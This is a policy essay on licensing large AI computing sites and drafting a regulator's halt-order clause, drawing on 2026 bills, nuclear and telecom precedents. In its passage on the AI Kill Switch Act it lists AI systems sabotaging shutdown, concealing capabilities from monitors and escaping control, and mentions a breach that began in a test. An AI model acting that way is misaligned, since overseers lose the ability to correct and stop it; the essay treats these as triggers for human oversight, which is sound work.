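The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would regulate operation more bluntly. Besides the pause on advanced AI development and the approval process already described, it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these a system's ability to deceive humans or modify its own functions. Companies would have to submit plans before development, and the new AI department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", according to the summary by Sanders and Casar. That would cover training at the example site, but the summary mentions no site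 license.

Sanders's earlier U.S. Senate bill, S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would bar building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects, including federal review of AI products, protection from job losses, electricity bills and union labor. Existing data centers could keep running. However, the bill defines a data center to include its server racks, so replacing old chips with better ones might count as a forbidden upgrade, in which case the site would slowly fall behind the state of the art.

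S. 4214 would also let the Energy Secretary use subpoenas and inspections to verify compliance and gather material for quarterly reports. The reports would cover water, noise, wages and energy, but not workloads. The bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Few countries could meet all the requirements, so in practice the ban would be close to an embargo.

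| Bill | Effect on a site already running | Power to stop computing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act (H.R. 11175) | Needs an operating permit from 2028 | None reported | House Energy and Commerce and Natural Resources committees |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Duties fall on the developer | Commerce Secretary may suspend work on a model | House Energy and Commerce and Science committees |
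| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development must pause | Through the pause and the ban | Unveiled in September; sponsors seeking support |
| S. 4214 | May run but not upgrade | None | Senate Commerce Committee |

All four bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they pass first, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress and are likely to introduce a range of AI and data center bills, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The report also cites the bank ING's view that sweeping federal limits on data center construction are unlikely while Trump is in office.

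Forecasts about this Congress deserve some caution. After the November election, the investment firm TD Cowen gave BAAJA a 25 percent chance of passing, and it passed within weeks. But Trump endorsed BAAJA. He probably would not endorse a licensing bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A narrower bill with Republican sponsors has better prospects, and the FRONTIER Act is the obvious candidate. Kyler reports in *Legislation to control AI is promising* that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are also negotiating a national safety framework.

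### Drafting a licensing statute

The best statute would probably combine Dingell's operating permit with the halt order in the FRONTIER Act. It would forbid anyone to run a cluster above the threshold without a license, authorize the regulator to impose the four conditions, and make large tenants directly answerable to the regulator. It should also make every license subject to later changes in the law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has such a provision, which makes it harder for a plant owner to argue that it is bound only by the rules in force when its license was issued.

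I would be wary of giving the job to the Energy Department, as Dingell's bill does.

The Department of Energy has useful experience, since it runs supercomputers and oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. But it is recruiting companies to build AI data centers on its land, so it would be licensing projects it had promoted. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and licensed nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely for that reason.

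### California's SB 1047

The earlier text closest to a site license is one section of SB 1047, a bill that the California legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the following month. Most of the bill dealt with developers, but this section put duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster". The bill defined a cluster as machines joined by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a maximum capacity of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

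The bill's definition did not specify a number format, so 8-bit operations would have counted. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the bill would have covered the example site.

The duties applied when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, which generally meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Renting the whole example site for 29 days would meet both tests, at about $139 million. The operator would then have had to:

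- identify the customer, its means of payment and its business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, with the date and time of each access;
- keep records of its compliance for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request;
- have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources used to train or operate models under the customer's control.

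The shutdown duty covered operating models as well as training them, but it required only the capability to shut them down. The section didn't specify who could order a shutdown, how many minutes "promptly" allowed or what the operator should preserve. The access records would have shown who logged in and when, but not which chips ran the job or how much computation it used. A drafter could copy the customer checks almost word for word but would have to write most of the rest.

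Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove as dangerous. This objection applies to any computation threshold. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that left out the earlier bill's duties on cluster operators.

### Data center law abroad

Several foreign governments can already inspect data centers or give them orders, usually under cybersecurity law. The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers companies that provide data center services. It requires that national regulators be able to inspect the larger ones on site, carry out random checks, and issue binding instructions. If a company fails to comply by a deadline, the regulator can temporarily suspend a certification or authorization for its services, or ask a court or another body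 to do so.

That last power applies only where a data center has an authorization that can be suspended, so it may achieve little in a country that does not license data centers. NIS2 also enforces cybersecurity duties, and a well-defended site could train a dangerous model without breaking any of them. Its definition of data center services excludes in-house data centers, where some developers train their models.

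The EU's AI Act separately lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, an amount of computation the example site could perform in three days. The Commission's powers apply to the provider and the European market, and do not let it make a data center operator cut the power.

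Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, avoids the in-house gap. It covers data centers of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more if a company runs them only for itself. It would also let ministers direct a regulated company to take specific steps when national security required it. This power is broad enough that it might support a halt order, but the bill would not require sites to be ready to carry one out.

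Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 provides a similar power with stricter safeguards. A minister can direct the owner or operator of a critical asset to do or stop doing something to reduce a security risk. The minister must first obtain an adverse assessment from the domestic intelligence agency, try to negotiate in good faith, and be satisfied that no other regulatory system could address the risk. Those steps protect the company but may take longer than an AI emergency allows. Data centers count as critical mainly when they serve governments or hold important data for other critical infrastructure, so a site that only trains models might fall outside the act.

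China comes closest in legal form. A company that sells internet data center services there needs a telecommunications operating license, which the authorities can revoke. But the license covers the business of hosting other people's equipment and data, regardless of how much computation is involved, and it was not designed for a company training models on its own machines.

An American drafter can learn from the British coverage of in-house sites and the Australian limits on ministers. A license would mainly add a requirement that the operator prepare for a halt, which is still needed under any of these laws.

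### Sites already running

Many large clusters will already be operating when a new statute takes effect. It would be better to let these sites continue under a provisional license, as long as they apply on time, than to exempt them or require a full license on the first day. An exemption would leave out some of the most dangerous sites and reward companies that built quickly. Requiring a full license immediately would force existing sites to shut down while the regulator read their applications.

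The bills of 2026 differ widely on how long to give existing data centers. The GRID Act would let those connected to the grid run for up to ten years if they obtained an annual federal certificate that they did not raise electricity rates, or paid to offset the increase, according to a summary in Congress.wiki's *GRID Act*. Ten years is far too long for AI, given that GPT-4 is only three years old. If Congress passes a reintroduced version of Dingell's bill in mid-2027 and keeps its 2028 date, existing sites will start to need permits before the Energy Department's year for writing rules ends in mid-2028.

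Some of the four conditions take longer to meet than others. The operator of the example site could accept the halt duty and the inspection right immediately, because neither requires new equipment. It might need 90 days to produce a basic workload log from its scheduling software and to change its contracts with tenants, and 180 days to write and rehearse a shutdown procedure. It could wait until it next replaces its chips to rewire the site so that staff can cut power to one tenant's racks at a time. These periods are guesses, and the regulator should adjust them after seeing a few sites.

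Later changes to license conditions also need a rule, such as the backfit rule in nuclear licensing. In its long-standing form, the backfit rule applies when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to change an existing plant's equipment, design or procedures because of a new requirement or a new interpretation of an old one. The commission must show that the change would substantially increase public protection and that this increase justifies the cost.

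Exceptions cover changes that bring a plant into compliance with existing rules or that are necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. In an emergency, the commission can impose the change first and document its reasons later. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, it used the adequate protection exception to order American plants to prepare for a long loss of power.

The exception's legal history matters for drafting. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could be read to let the commission consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The commission rewrote the rule to exclude costs from that decision, and the court upheld the new version in 1989.

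A similar rule would reassure AI operators that the regulator could not keep adding demands after they had spent billions of dollars. But the cost test would be much harder to apply, because nobody has data on frontier models comparable to the decades of data nuclear engineers have on how often pumps and valves fail. For a drill that idled the example site for a day, the regulator could put the cost at about $4.8 million in lost rent but could only guess at the benefit, and the operator could challenge that guess in court.

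The statute should therefore exempt the four conditions, and urgent changes needed to keep them working, from any cost test. For other new demands, such as a more detailed log format, the regulator could publish its reasons and a cost estimate, and let operators propose cheaper alternatives. It would not have to quantify the risk of a catastrophe.

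## Writing the suspension clause

The suspension clause is the license condition that lets the regulator order a halt. Its drafter has to decide who may issue the order, what they must find first, which activities it covers, how severe it can be, how long it lasts, what hearing the operator gets and how the order ends. American nuclear law has had working rules on most of these points since the 1960s. The AI Kill Switch Act sets rules on many of them for AI companies, but with gaps that matter for a data center.

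### The nuclear procedure

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses one procedure, 10 CFR 2.202, to modify, suspend or revoke a license. Under the rule's current text (eCFR, *§ 2.202 Orders*), the NRC must allege in its order a violation, a potentially hazardous condition or other facts that justify acting, and specify what it proposes to do. It can therefore act against a plant that has broken no rule.

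The licensee normally has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and to demand a hearing. Anyone else the order might harm can ask for a hearing in the same period. An ordinary order takes effect at a later date, so the licensee can contest it first. That delay would be too long in an AI emergency, because in 20 days the example site could do another 7×10^25 FLOP of training, more than three times Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

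In urgent cases, the NRC can make an order immediately effective and hold the hearing afterwards. It must state its reasons and find either that public health, safety or interest requires this or that the violation was willful. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies generally, lets them skip advance notice in the same two situations, so a new AI regulator could do the same.

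The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) explains that willfulness is a separate ground because the agency depends on licensees to tell it the truth. The NRC counts careless disregard as a form of willfulness. An AI regulator should too, since an operator might otherwise ignore obvious signs that a tenant was lying about its jobs.

A licensee can challenge an order's immediate effect separately from the order itself. It files a motion arguing that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error, and attaches affidavits or other evidence. NRC staff have five days to respond. A presiding officer then decides, generally within 15 days, and may hear live witnesses but can't allow subpoenas or discovery.

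The rule divides the burden of proof. The licensee has the "burden of going forward", which means it must start the challenge and produce some evidence. The staff has the "burden of persuasion", so it loses if the presiding officer remains unconvinced. But the staff needs only "adequate evidence", which an NRC licensing board described in 2005 as reliable, probative and substantial, though not necessarily preponderant, so it can win without showing that its allegations are more likely true than false. It must meet this test for both the grounds of the order and the need to act immediately.

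The order remains in force throughout because the presiding officer cannot stay it. If the licensee wins, the presiding officer refers the decision to the commissioners, and the order continues until they act. The rule sets no deadline for them to do so. A decision in the staff's favor is the agency's final decision on immediate effect. At the example site, a full halt lasting 15 days would cost $72 million in lost rent at two dollars per chip-hour.

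The Atomic Energy Act adds stronger powers. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the NRC can revoke a license if it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing the original application. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public health, it can also enter a plant and operate it before following any of the usual procedures, but it must pay for the use. Once Congress has declared a war or national emergency, the U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* lets the NRC suspend any license if it thinks the common defense requires the suspension.

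### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security halt AI systems. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. The text cited here is dated July 13.

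The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

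The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could require the company to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or shut the system down. The Secretary would also write rules on what companies must be technically able to do, and in doing so would have to consider milder measures, such as throttling the system's inference rate or computing power, disabling one capability, or moving whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

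On receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

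This is faster than the nuclear procedure but gives the company less protection. The Secretary who issued the order also decides the petition, with no independent hearing and no stated standard of evidence. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no criteria for lifting it. The Secretary must report to Congress the reasons for an order, but the bill doesn't require the order itself to include them, so a company could comply fully and still not know what it had to fix.

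### Where the bill falls short

The bill's emergency power applies only after an incident, but some supporters describe it more broadly. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the part on technical capability.

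Lieu's office also says the bill would deal with a recent episode in which the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking capabilities. But a dangerous capability alone is not a covered incident, so the Secretary could not have ordered a halt under this text unless one of those models had concealed something, escaped control or met another item on the list.

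The definition is too wide in other respects. An AI system that pursues an unintended goal counts as having escaped control even if it does no harm. Current systems often misunderstand instructions, so an official who wanted a pretext for a suspension order could probably find one.

The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, or other structured testing. The exclusion is sensible because developers might stop looking for dangerous behavior if finding it could get their models shut down. But the July breach began in a test. The government could have argued that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, requires a controlled environment, and that the attack on Hugging Face took place outside the test environment. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion still applied.

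Another weak point is that the bill names inference but not training. The listed measures are only examples, so the Secretary might still order a company to stop training, but the company could challenge the order as going beyond the bill. Companies also have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In that time, the example site could do 5×10^25 FLOP of training, so an order based on the report could come too late to stop a run.

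Finally, the bill applies to companies that sell access to an AI system and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, which is about 21 days of renting the whole example site. A developer that keeps its only large model for internal use and someone running stolen weights without selling access would both fall outside the bill. The operator of the example site would too, because the $1.75 billion a year it could earn would come from renting out chips, not from an AI system. The Secretary would update both definitions by rule every year, which might close some of these gaps, though a court could object if the new definition covered a company that only rents out chips.

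### Telecommunications models

India's Unified License is a contract between the government and a telecommunications company, and its suspension clause is very broad. The Department of Telecommunications' *License Agreement for Unified License* (2024) lets the department suspend all or part of a license at any time if "in the opinion of the Licensor" it should do so for the public interest, state security or the proper running of the network. The department can suspend without notice if the situation warrants it. It accepts no liability for the company's losses, although it waives the license fee while the whole license is suspended.

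Another paragraph of the license requires 60 days' notice for a suspension in the public interest, except in a war, national emergency or similar situation. This gives companies little protection, since the first paragraph allows the department to suspend a license for the same reason without notice. The license also makes the department's decision "final and binding" but sends disputes to a telecommunications tribunal, so a company would have to argue about whether the tribunal could review the decision.

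In June 2026 India began replacing these contracts with authorizations under statutory rules. Existing licenses may run to the end of their term unless the holder switches earlier, according to *Telecommunications authorisation regime, 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm JSA. One suspension power in the new rules is much better drafted, because the company knows what it did wrong and how to end the suspension. Certain companies must have their interception systems available for demonstration within 15 days of starting service, and those that don't may face immediate suspension until they fix the deficiencies, according to Khaitan & Co (2026), another law firm. An AI license could treat a site without a working shutdown procedure the same way.

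Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, gives the President emergency power over communications. The President can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, but can close wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. The power over wire ends at most six months after the war or threat does, or earlier if both houses of Congress pass a concurrent resolution.

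JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the section's powers "sweeping and perhaps troubling", and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes them as rarely used and vague. A President might argue that a data center's network links are a wire facility. Closing those links would cut off remote users, but a training run could continue if its data were already on site.

The provision for a concurrent resolution is also unreliable. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't override the executive without presenting its decision to the President, who can veto it. A fixed expiry date is safer because it takes effect without a vote.

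| Regime | Who orders | Required finding | Notice | Review | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 10 CFR 2.202 | NRC | Violation, hazard or other sufficient facts | 20 days to answer, or immediate effect for safety or willfulness | Presiding officer, generally within 15 days, then courts | Set by the order or a later decision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | None | Same Secretary within 5 days; D.C. Circuit | No limit stated |
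| India's Unified License | Telecommunications department | Its own opinion that the public interest, security or the network requires it | 60 days, or none | Telecommunications tribunal | No limit stated |
| Section 706 (wire) | President | Proclaimed war or threat of war | None | No special procedure | At most six months after the war or threat |

### A draft clause

The clause below is for the example site. It assumes that Congress has created a regulator with several commissioners, who appoint a director to run it, and that independent hearing officers decide disputes.

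1. The director, or a deputy named in advance, may send the operator a written halt order. The order lapses after 72 hours unless a majority of the commissioners confirm it.
2. The director must have adequate evidence for at least one of three grounds:
   - A job at the site has caused serious harm, or a model there has evaded its developer's control outside a contained test.
   - A job at the site creates a substantial risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, and waiting for a hearing could make the harm impossible to prevent.
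   - The operator or a large tenant has willfully falsified the workload log or refused entry to inspectors.
3. The order may cover training, post-training, inference, testing and the copying of model weights. It also binds any tenant or developer that receives it, at every site where the job runs.
4. The director may slow the named jobs, restrict them (for example, by cutting their access to outside networks), suspend them, or shut down everything except the services that the license exempts. The director must choose the mildest measure that would reasonably deal with the danger.
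5. The order must state the facts, the evidence, the jobs it covers, the time allowed and the conditions for lifting it. The operator must begin to comply on receipt, bring the jobs to the safe state and confirm that it has done so.
6. A confirmed order lasts up to 30 days. The commissioners may renew it for 30 days at a time on fresh findings, but it may not exceed 90 days unless a hearing officer has upheld it after a full hearing.
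7. The operator, a tenant or the developer may challenge the order's immediate effect at any time. The regulator must answer within two days, and a hearing officer must decide within seven days of the challenge. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the regulator has the burden of persuasion.
8. If the hearing officer rules against the regulator, the order lapses after 48 hours unless the commissioners vote to keep it and publish their reasons. The challenger may then go directly to the D.C. Circuit.
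9. When the operator reports that it has met the conditions for lifting the order, the regulator has five days to lift it or explain what is missing. If the regulator doesn't answer, a hearing officer decides within five more days.

Parts of this clause need support in the statute, because a license can't give a court jurisdiction or bind a developer that never signed it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar problem with people who caused violations but weren't licensees, and in 1991 it changed its rules so it could issue orders to them too.

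### Who gives the order

The clause gives the first decision to the director because one person has to be able to act at night or on a weekend. The commissioners must then vote within 72 hours, which protects the operator from a director who is mistaken or under political pressure. If they refused to confirm a full shutdown, the site would already have lost $14 million in rent.

The protection depends on who the commissioners are. The NRC has five commissioners, no more than three of whom can belong to the same party, and an AI regulator should have a similar rule. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to a cabinet secretary, who can act just as quickly but is a political ally of the President. The clause gives the President no role, though in a war he could still use whatever emergency powers Congress has given him.

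The clause also omits the power to take over the site, which both the Atomic Energy Act and India's Unified License include. A nuclear regulator may need to run a plant because the reactor needs cooling and a city needs the electricity. An AI site needs much less attention once its jobs have stopped. A government that could seize 100,000 chips for its own use would also have a motive to declare an emergency for reasons other than safety.

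### Acting on a forecast

The second ground lets the director act before any harm has occurred. This is the most contestable part of the clause, but without it the license would often fail when it was most needed. Suppose the tenant with 60,000 chips is four days from finishing a training run, and the developer's tests show that the unfinished model can already break into well-defended networks. The tenant plans to copy the weights abroad as soon as training ends. No incident has occurred, so the AI Kill Switch Act would not apply. Once the weights are abroad, halting work at this site would achieve little.

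The nuclear rule already permits action on a "potentially hazardous condition", so the NRC does not have to wait for a leak. NRC engineers can often estimate how likely a cracked pipe is to fail, but nobody can reliably make such an estimate for a frontier model. The clause therefore requires adequate evidence about a particular job, such as test results, logged behavior or a security failure. A general belief that large training runs are dangerous would not be enough, even if it were correct. A government that wanted to stop all such runs should openly ask Congress for that power.

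The risk doesn't need to be very high to justify a short suspension. Suspending the tenant's 60,000 chips for seven days would cost about $20 million in rent. If the possible damage is $1 billion, the lowest amount that satisfies the clause, the suspension is worth its cost when it reduces the chance of that damage by more than 2 percentage points. Counting the developer's lost time, which might be worth more than the rent, would raise that threshold, and counting possible deaths would lower it.

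The best objection is that a forecast is hard to disprove once the regulator has acted on it. If the halted model never causes harm, the director can claim that the order worked. The order must therefore state the conditions for lifting it. In the tenant's case, it might require an outside evaluator to repeat the tests and the developer either to show that the first results were wrong or to secure the weights. The order should also let the evaluator run the model in isolation during the halt for those tests.

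Even with these limits, directors will sometimes stop a harmless job. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's approach, they would instead act late on some dangerous ones. The clause accepts more mistaken halts to avoid late ones, because a developer can resume a mistakenly halted job from a checkpoint at some financial cost, but nobody can recall weights that have spread.

### Activities and degrees

The list includes training, post-training and inference so that nobody has to argue about which one a job involves. It includes testing because of the July breach. A model that misbehaves inside a contained test does not trigger the first ground, so that developers keep looking for problems. As in the tenant's case, the results can still be evidence under the second ground if the developer intends to carry on without fixing what it found.

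The four degrees suit different situations. Slowing inference can limit how much harm a model does while investigators work out what is wrong. Slowing training is less effective, because a run at half speed on 60,000 chips would still complete about 10^24 FLOP a day, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for an entire run. Cutting network access might be enough for the first few hours with the tenant that plans to export its weights. Suspension would be better after that, because the model would otherwise keep improving.

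A shutdown of the whole site should be rare. It makes sense if the workload log can't show which chips are running the dangerous job, or if a model has gained control of the site's management software. The operator could always argue that a milder measure would have worked, so the clause requires only that the director's choice be reasonable. A hearing officer should not second-guess whether the director should have suspended 40,000 chips or 45,000.

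A halt can also harm tenants who have done nothing wrong. Khaitan & Co note that in India a suspended virtual network operator, which resells another company's network, must offer its customers a free move to that company's service. An AI license could similarly require the operator to release tenants from their contracts if a halt lasts more than a week and the order doesn't cover their jobs.

### Time limits, hearings and restart

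Temporary orders tend to last. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered companies holding radioactive material to adopt interim security measures. It rescinded the orders only after permanent rules had replaced them, and the NRC's *Security Orders and Requirements* dates those rules to 2013. Keeping the orders in force that long may have been reasonable for locks and background checks, which let a company keep operating. But a halt order stops the business, so the commissioners should have to justify it again every 30 days.

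Without the 90-day limit on suspension, the regulator would have little reason to finish the full hearing, and many tenants would probably leave in the meantime. But a dangerous job could restart if the hearing ran past the limit, so the hearing officer should be able to extend the order by the length of any delay the operator caused.

The seven days allowed for the first challenge are about half the NRC's usual time. They match the longest wait under the AI Kill Switch Act, which occurs when a company petitions at the last moment. Seven days should be enough because the hearing officer considers only whether the evidence is adequate, and the full hearing can examine the rest. The tenant and developer can also bring challenges, because the operator may lack access to the tenant's code and the developer's test results.

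Keeping the order in force during a challenge is harsh on an innocent company, but otherwise any company could keep training for another week by filing a motion. The clause is softer than the nuclear rule in one respect. A licensee that wins before the NRC's presiding officer could wait indefinitely for the NRC's commissioners to act, whereas the clause would give the data center commissioners 48 hours. Federal courts could still suspend an order while reviewing it, and the statute should preserve that power.

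The restart rule sends a petition to a hearing officer if the official responsible doesn't respond. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, no response counts as refusal, so an agency can refuse a petition by ignoring it. If no response counted as approval, a dangerous job could restart because an official missed a deadline. Using a hearing officer avoids both results but can add up to five days.

Whether to compensate operators for a suspension is a harder choice. Under Section 706 and the Atomic Energy Act, the government pays owners when it uses their facilities, but not when it only closes them, and India's license disclaims all liability. An AI license could waive fees during a full suspension, as India's does. Paying for every suspension would make the regulator reluctant to order one, but paying nothing would be unfair to an operator whose site was closed on inadequate evidence. In those cases,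 the operator could receive a capped payment from a fund to which all licensees contribute, so that the director would not have to worry about the regulator's budget.

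## What past halt orders show

Governments have halted licensed businesses often enough for past cases to test parts of the draft clause. The closest cases are from nuclear power and telecommunications, and a US order of June 2026 that took two AI models offline. No government in these cases stopped the chips in a data center, so they are better evidence about how regulators and companies behave than about the engineering of a shutdown.

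| Case | Legal basis | Time to comply | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | Immediately effective NRC order | 36 hours | Two years | Plant restarted under new controls |
| Davis-Besse, 2001 | NRC order, drafted but not issued | None | Plant ran about six weeks past the drafted deadline | Inspection found severe corrosion |
| Biblis, 2011 | German Atomic Energy Act | At once | Three months | Courts held the order unlawful |
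| China Telecom Americas, 2021 | Communications Act of 1934 | 60 days | Permanent | Court upheld the revocation |
| Two Anthropic models, 2026 | Export control law | At once | 18 days | Government lifted the order after talks |

### Peach Bottom: an order obeyed

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office heard that operators at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, had been sleeping in the control room. A week later the agency ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already down for refueling. The order took effect immediately, as the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission noted.

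The NRC used that week to check the tip. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) explains that investigators validated the reports before the agency acted. An NRC official testified that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once dozed at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

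The NRC acted even though no equipment had failed, because it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Management's attitude seems to have mattered a great deal. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* describes a deliberate practice that managers knew about and tolerated. When the NRC dealt with sleeping security officers at the same plant in 2008, it neither shut the reactors nor fined the company.

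The draft clause has no equivalent ground. If nobody at the example site watched the alarms at night, the director could act only after finding a substantial risk from a particular job or willful falsification of the log. A drafter should add a fourth ground, for an operator that can't show it could carry out a halt order. Because this danger develops more slowly, the operator should normally get a few days to fix the problem before the order takes effect.

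The nuclear regulator's timing is a poor model for AI. A week of checking was quick for a nuclear regulator, but in a week the example site could do 2.4×10^25 FLOP of training, more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Another 36 hours would add 5×10^24 FLOP.

Restarting the plant took much longer than shutting it down. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by Congress's audit agency, judged the NRC's handling of the restart reasonable but found that the NRC needed restart criteria. The NRC had no standard list of what it or a utility should do after a shutdown. For this restart, it approved a corrective plan, inspected the plant several times, arranged independent reviews and held public meetings. It had also told the utility to reduce its repair backlog, and GAO reports that the utility then discovered the backlog was larger than it had thought.

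The commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the Peach Bottom order two years after issuing it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Even then, the plant had to complete a technical checklist before returning to full power. At the example site, a full halt of that length would cost $3.5 billion in rent. Some of the delay at Peach Bottom came from replacing a bad management culture, which a deadline could not have sped up. But a company can't plan its repairs while the regulator is still deciding what to require, which is a good reason for the draft clause to require that the order itself state the conditions for lifting it.

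The proposed fines were small by comparison. The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, a record at the time, and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each. It had never fined individual operators before, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

### Davis-Besse: an order withheld

In late 2001, NRC staff were worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. They drafted an order to close the plant by December 31 for an inspection. The draft still appears in a list of NRC files.

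FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to keep running until a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March. NIRS, an antinuclear group, says NRC staff had already concluded that violations at the plant created a potentially hazardous condition, a finding that is enough for an order under the agency's rules. The NRC shelved the order anyway and accepted a compromise shutdown date of February 16, 2002.

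On March 7, during that shutdown, the company found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid, where leaking coolant had corroded the metal. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

The NRC's Inspector General investigated why the staff had waited. According to ENR, an engineering trade magazine, he concluded that they allowed the delay largely because they were concerned about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The commissioners were furious, and Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied as chairman that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

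The six-week delay probably added little to the damage, since a cavity of that size takes years to form. But the NRC didn't know about the cavity when it agreed to wait, so it was weighing FirstEnergy's costs against a risk it had not measured. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the later date, and agreed to pay $28 million.

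A six-week delay could matter much more for an AI regulator than for a nuclear one, because a model in training may gain new abilities every week, while a reactor's danger during a delay depends mostly on damage already done. Between December 31 and February 16, the example site could do 1.6×10^26 FLOP of training, about eight times the compute used to train GPT-4.

The draft clause restrains a director who acts too readily, but not one who gives way in a private meeting. If staff recommend a halt in writing and the director refuses or postpones it, the license law should require the director to record why and tell the commissioners within a day. The director could still consider the operator's costs, but would have to put a figure on them. A written record would have helped at the NRC, where the Inspector General and the commissioners later disagreed about the staff's reasoning.

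### Biblis and China Telecom: orders in court

Days after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Germany's federal and state governments acted on a general fear and agreed to close the country's oldest reactors for three months. The state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to take the Biblis nuclear plant offline under a section of the Atomic Energy Act that covers dangers and breaches of a license.

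RWE sued, and in February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court held the order unlawful because the state had not given the company a proper hearing or shown a danger at Biblis that justified the closure. The Federal Administrative Court refused the state's appeal that December. By then a new law had permanently closed Biblis, so RWE could seek only damages, and it claimed €235 million.

An AI regulator could easily face similar pressure if a model at a foreign data center caused many deaths and voters wanted every large cluster in the United States switched off the next morning. The draft clause would let the director halt the example site if it was running the same model or one with the same tested abilities. It would not allow a halt just because the site was large, even though refusing might look timid during a crisis.

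In April 2020 the Federal Communications Commission ordered China Telecom Americas, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier, to show why it should keep its authority to provide service in the United States. The commission revoked that authority in October 2021, finding that the Chinese government could exploit and control the company and that the company had broken its mitigation agreement. It gave the company 60 days to stop the services it provided under that authority.

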